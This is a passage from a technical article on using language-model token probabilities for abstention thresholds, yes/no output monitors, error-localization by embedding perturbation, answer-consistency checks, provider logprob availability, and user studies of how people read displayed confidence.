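In the quantization test, Salem and colleagues fitted a new threshold at each precision. Qwen's error stayed at about 7% at 16, 8 and 4 bits, while the share of questions it answered fell from 84.9% to 81.3% and then 75.6%. Gemma's share fell from 29.4% to 5.8%. The test doesn't show that an old threshold would still work after quantization, and it could fail badly. In the 4-bit version of Qwen3-0.6B that Khan and colleagues tested, accuracy fell by 14 points while average confidence barely moved, so a threshold from the 16-bit model would have let through many more errors. Run-to-run variation at a fixed precision is usually too small to require a new threshold, though it can push an answer near the threshold to the other side.

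Refitting takes a few hundred labels. Llama could answer only 28% of the test questions within the error limit with 50 labeled science questions, 56% with 100, and 70% with 500. The labels also have to be accurate. Qwen answered 85% of the questions with accurate labels, 57% when 5% of the labels were wrong, and only 8.5% when 10% were wrong. At that last level, even a perfect model would appear to have an error rate of 10%, so almost no threshold can meet the limit.

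### A monitor that answers yes or no

Probabilities can also help to monitor another model's output. A classifier model reads each output together with a question such as "Does this message reveal a customer's address?" and the program compares the probabilities of its two possible answers:

score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

This has two advantages over reading the classifier's written answer. The score ranks the outputs, so reviewers who have time for 200 messages a day can read the 200 with the highest scores. Because the answer is a single token from a fixed list, the classifier also doesn't split its probability among different wordings. Chen and colleagues recommend short, predefined answers for the same reason.

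A monitor needs only discrimination to send the highest-scoring messages to reviewers, but reading a score of 0.90 as a 90% chance of a violation requires calibration and the right base rate. For example, a developer might calibrate the monitor on a test set in which 10% of the messages are violations, then use it where only 0.5% are. The odds of a violation before reading the message fall from 1 to 9 to 1 to 199, a factor of about 22. If violations look the same in both places, a score of 0.90 now means odds of 9/22, or a probability of 29%. The order of the scores doesn't change, because every message's odds fall by the same factor, but false alarms at any fixed threshold may overwhelm the reviewers.

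The program should store the difference between the logprobs of "yes" and "no" instead of a rounded score, because rounding can erase the ranking of scores close to 1. It is also better to read the score before the classifier writes any reasoning, because a "yes" or "no" given afterward mostly repeats the conclusion of that reasoning. If the classifier needs to reason, the share of "yes" answers over several runs is more informative than the score from a single run.

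### Alarms on unlikely tokens

Another kind of monitor flags improbable tokens in the output. *LLM-FACETS* (Lucas, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026), an auditing tool for non-programmers, uses low token probabilities to mark regions where the risk of hallucination is higher. *LLMbench* (Berry, 2026) has a similar display, but it colors tokens with a probability below about 70% to show scholars where the text could have gone another way. In two short responses about an essay by Italo Calvino, 174 tokens, roughly a quarter of the text, were below that threshold, so a monitor using it would have flagged all of them.

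Berry's interpretation is usually the better one, because most low probabilities occur where several wordings would fit and split the probability among them. In the earlier football puzzle, an alarm for tokens below 0.7 would flag the harmless "At" and miss the mistaken "left". Confident errors, such as a popular misconception or a wrong conclusion repeated after reasoning, have even higher probabilities. Using entropy instead doesn't help much, since it is also high where many wordings would fit, and small errors in the probabilities of thousands of unlikely tokens can inflate it.

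Wen and colleagues look instead for tokens whose probabilities are unstable. They slightly change the embeddings (the vectors that represent the preceding tokens at the model's input) and recompute the probability of every token the model wrote. In the puzzle, one such change lowered the probability of "At" from 0.252 to 0.248, a logprob drop of 0.016, and that of "left" from 0.773 to 0.696, a drop of 0.105. An inference depends much more on the details of the preceding text than a harmless choice of wording does.

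They tried two versions. One adds random noise 20 times and measures how much each token's logprob varies. The other, which usually worked better, moves all the embeddings a small step in a direction that makes the whole response less likely, and measures how far each logprob falls. For each model, Wen and colleagues collected 300 responses with errors in math and 300 in logic, and used GPT-5.6 to mark the first wrong sentence in each. The table shows how often that sentence was among the 10% that a method ranked as most uncertain:

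| Model | Math, lowest probability | Math, perturbation | Logic, lowest probability | Logic, perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19% | 45% | 21% | 42% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 21% | 35% | 27% | 40% |
| Mistral-7B | 16% | 34% | 15% | 35% |

Choosing sentences at random would find the error in about 10% of responses, so choosing them by low probability is only modestly better than guessing. Perturbation does much better but still misses more than half of the errors. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, its advantage was smaller (32% against 21% for gpt-oss-20b, with only 100 responses).

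Perturbation is also less suited to detecting false facts. When the models wrote biographies of celebrities, perturbation detected false claims with an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.68, compared with 0.78 to 0.89 for a method that checks whether a claim recurs in other sampled answers. A model's error about a birthplace can depend little on the preceding text, so perturbing that text may not affect it.

The better version adds only about 0.3 seconds to a 13-second response, but it needs access to the model's embeddings and gradients, which closed services don't provide. Its scores also can't be used alone to flag responses, because they rank positions within one response and may not be comparable between responses. Another method must first pick out the responses worth inspecting.

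### Four checks on an answer

Users who can run a model several times can change something that should make no difference and see whether the answer and its probability stay the same.

- **Reorder the options.** In a multiple-choice question, this shows whether the model is responding to the content of an option or to its position.
- **Rephrase the question.** If rewording moves an answer across the threshold, as in the *Fight Club* example, abstaining is the cautious choice.
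- **Sum over wordings.** For an open question, a user can sample perhaps ten answers and count how many mean the same thing.
- **Recompute at higher precision.** This is worthwhile only if the two leading answers are nearly tied. In BF16, that means a difference in logprobs of less than about 0.25.

None of these checks can catch an error that the model repeats in every order and wording. They also produce new scores, so a threshold fitted to scores from single answers doesn't apply to averaged scores.

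Reordering the options has the best evidence. A preference for a letter acts like a bonus added to that letter's logit. Suppose the right option of two should have a logit lead of 0.5, which is a probability of 0.62, but the letter A gets a bonus of 1. The right option then gets a probability of 0.82 when it is labeled A and 0.38 when it is labeled B. Averaging the two gives 0.60, close to the correct value. With four options, four orders are enough to put each option in each position once.

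In November 2026, Khan and colleagues measured how much this helps at ordinary 16-bit precision as well as in the heavily quantized models. Qwen3-0.6B changed its answer to 77% of the questions under at least one of eight orders of the options, and Qwen3-1.7B to 55%. Averaging over four orders raised accuracy from 49.4% to 54.8% for the smaller model and from 67.4% to 71.2% for the larger. The averaged answers were still somewhat sensitive to order. Averaging over four other orders, made by first reversing the options, changed the chosen answer on 19% of the questions for the smaller model and 15% for the larger.

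Averaging over four orders requires four passes through the model, but lower precision can offset part of the extra data reading. Rounding the weights to 6 bits did not reduce accuracy and cut the weight data read per pass to 39% of the 16-bit amount, so four 6-bit passes read about 1.6 times as much as one 16-bit pass. The four 6-bit passes reached accuracies of 55.9% and 72.0%. At 4 bits or fewer, rounding usually lost more accuracy than the extra orders gained for the same amount of data read. These figures come from two very small models, and stronger models may gain less from averaging because they are less sensitive to order.

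### Which services return logprobs

Most of these methods need logprobs, which the leading companies have been withdrawing from their strongest models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* says that developers must remove the logprob settings from a request unless its reasoning effort is "none", which GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't allow. Google's guide *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* demonstrates logprobs with Gemini 2.5 Flash. But when a developer asked on Google's forum about newer models (J_Kvt, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*), the reply was that the 3.X models no longer return logprobs and that this is intentional.

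| Provider | Models | Logprobs | Most tokens per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only without reasoning | 20 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | – |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | 20 |
| Google | Gemini 3 series | No | – |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-Chat (in 2025) | Yes | 20 |
| Self-hosted | Any open-weight model | Yes | Whole vocabulary |

The limit of 20 for Gemini comes from the documentation of LangChain, a programming library. Berry's tool also works with Anthropic's models, but Berry doesn't list Anthropic among the providers that supply logprobs. Some companies that host open-weight models, such as Fireworks and Together, return logprobs for selected models.

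Access to logprobs can change without much warning. A developer reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that a working program had begun to fail that day. Another developer found, in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, that the GPT-5.4 series returned a logprob for the chosen token but none for the alternatives. A system that depends on logprobs therefore needs a fallback.

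Twenty tokens are enough for a yes-or-no monitor, because if "no" is missing from the list, its probability must be below that of the last token shown. The restriction on reasoning is more serious. If the answers come from a model with reasoning on and the scores come from the same model with reasoning off, the scores measure a different process from the one that produced the answers. It may be better to have a separate open-weight model judge the answers, with a threshold fitted to that pair of models.

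Stated confidence, the other obvious substitute, has its own biases. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4o to label news items A (positive) or B (negative) and then state its confidence. For the same item, its stated confidence averaged 0.034 higher when it chose A than when it chose B. Selecting predictions by stated confidence also didn't improve the trading results.

### How people read a confidence display

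When a system shows its confidence to a person instead of applying a threshold, the result depends on how the person interprets the number. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight users of AI chatbots. Some took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was right. Others took it to be the share of the answer that was accurate, or how closely the answer followed its source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between interpretations during the interview.

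Warren and colleagues then showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics calculation or the dose of a medicine. The answer was right for some participants and wrong for others. Some screenshots showed only the question and answer, some also showed sources, and others also showed a high or low confidence rating, given as a label, a percentage (85% or 30%), a speech bubble or a phrase in the text.

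The displayed confidence had little effect on how accurate participants thought the answers were. On a five-point scale, they rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and low-confidence answers at 3.62. Their ratings of right and wrong answers differed by about the same amount. Initial trust was lowest when confidence was shown as a percentage, although most interviewees had said they preferred percentages. The displayed confidence was unrelated to whether an answer was right, so the experiment shows how confidence displays affect impressions, but not whether accurate displays would improve decisions.

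Participants then learned whether the answer was right. On average, trust rose by 0.45 points after a right answer and fell by 1.42 after a wrong one, and the type of indicator no longer made a significant difference. Trust fell further among people who had seen a high-confidence rating. Warren and colleagues suggest that a confident error seems worse because it breaks a promise, and they recommend cautious ratings. Some of the larger fall may reflect a higher starting point, since high-confidence ratings had made people more trusting.

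Their other recommendation, to explain what the number represents, is easier to support. "Of 100 answers with this score, about 60 are right" is harder to misread than "80% confident". To write it, the developer also has to replace the raw probability with a measured accuracy.

Hedged wording can also fail by making people less willing to accept any answer, right or wrong. According to *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), earlier research found that it made people accept fewer answers without making their decisions more accurate. The same paper describes a study in which showing people the AI's confidence didn't improve their decisions, because they also struggled with the cases on which the AI had low confidence.

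This affects the abstention rule, which gave abstaining a value of zero. If a withheld question goes to a reviewer who is right with probability h, and the review costs c points, the model should answer when

p ≥ h − c / (1 + k)

With k = 3, a cost of 0.4 and a reviewer who is right 90% of the time, the threshold is 0.80. If the reviewer is right only 70% of the time on the questions the model finds hard, the threshold falls to 0.60. Developers therefore need to measure reviewers' accuracy on the withheld questions, because reviewers may be much more accurate on ordinary ones.
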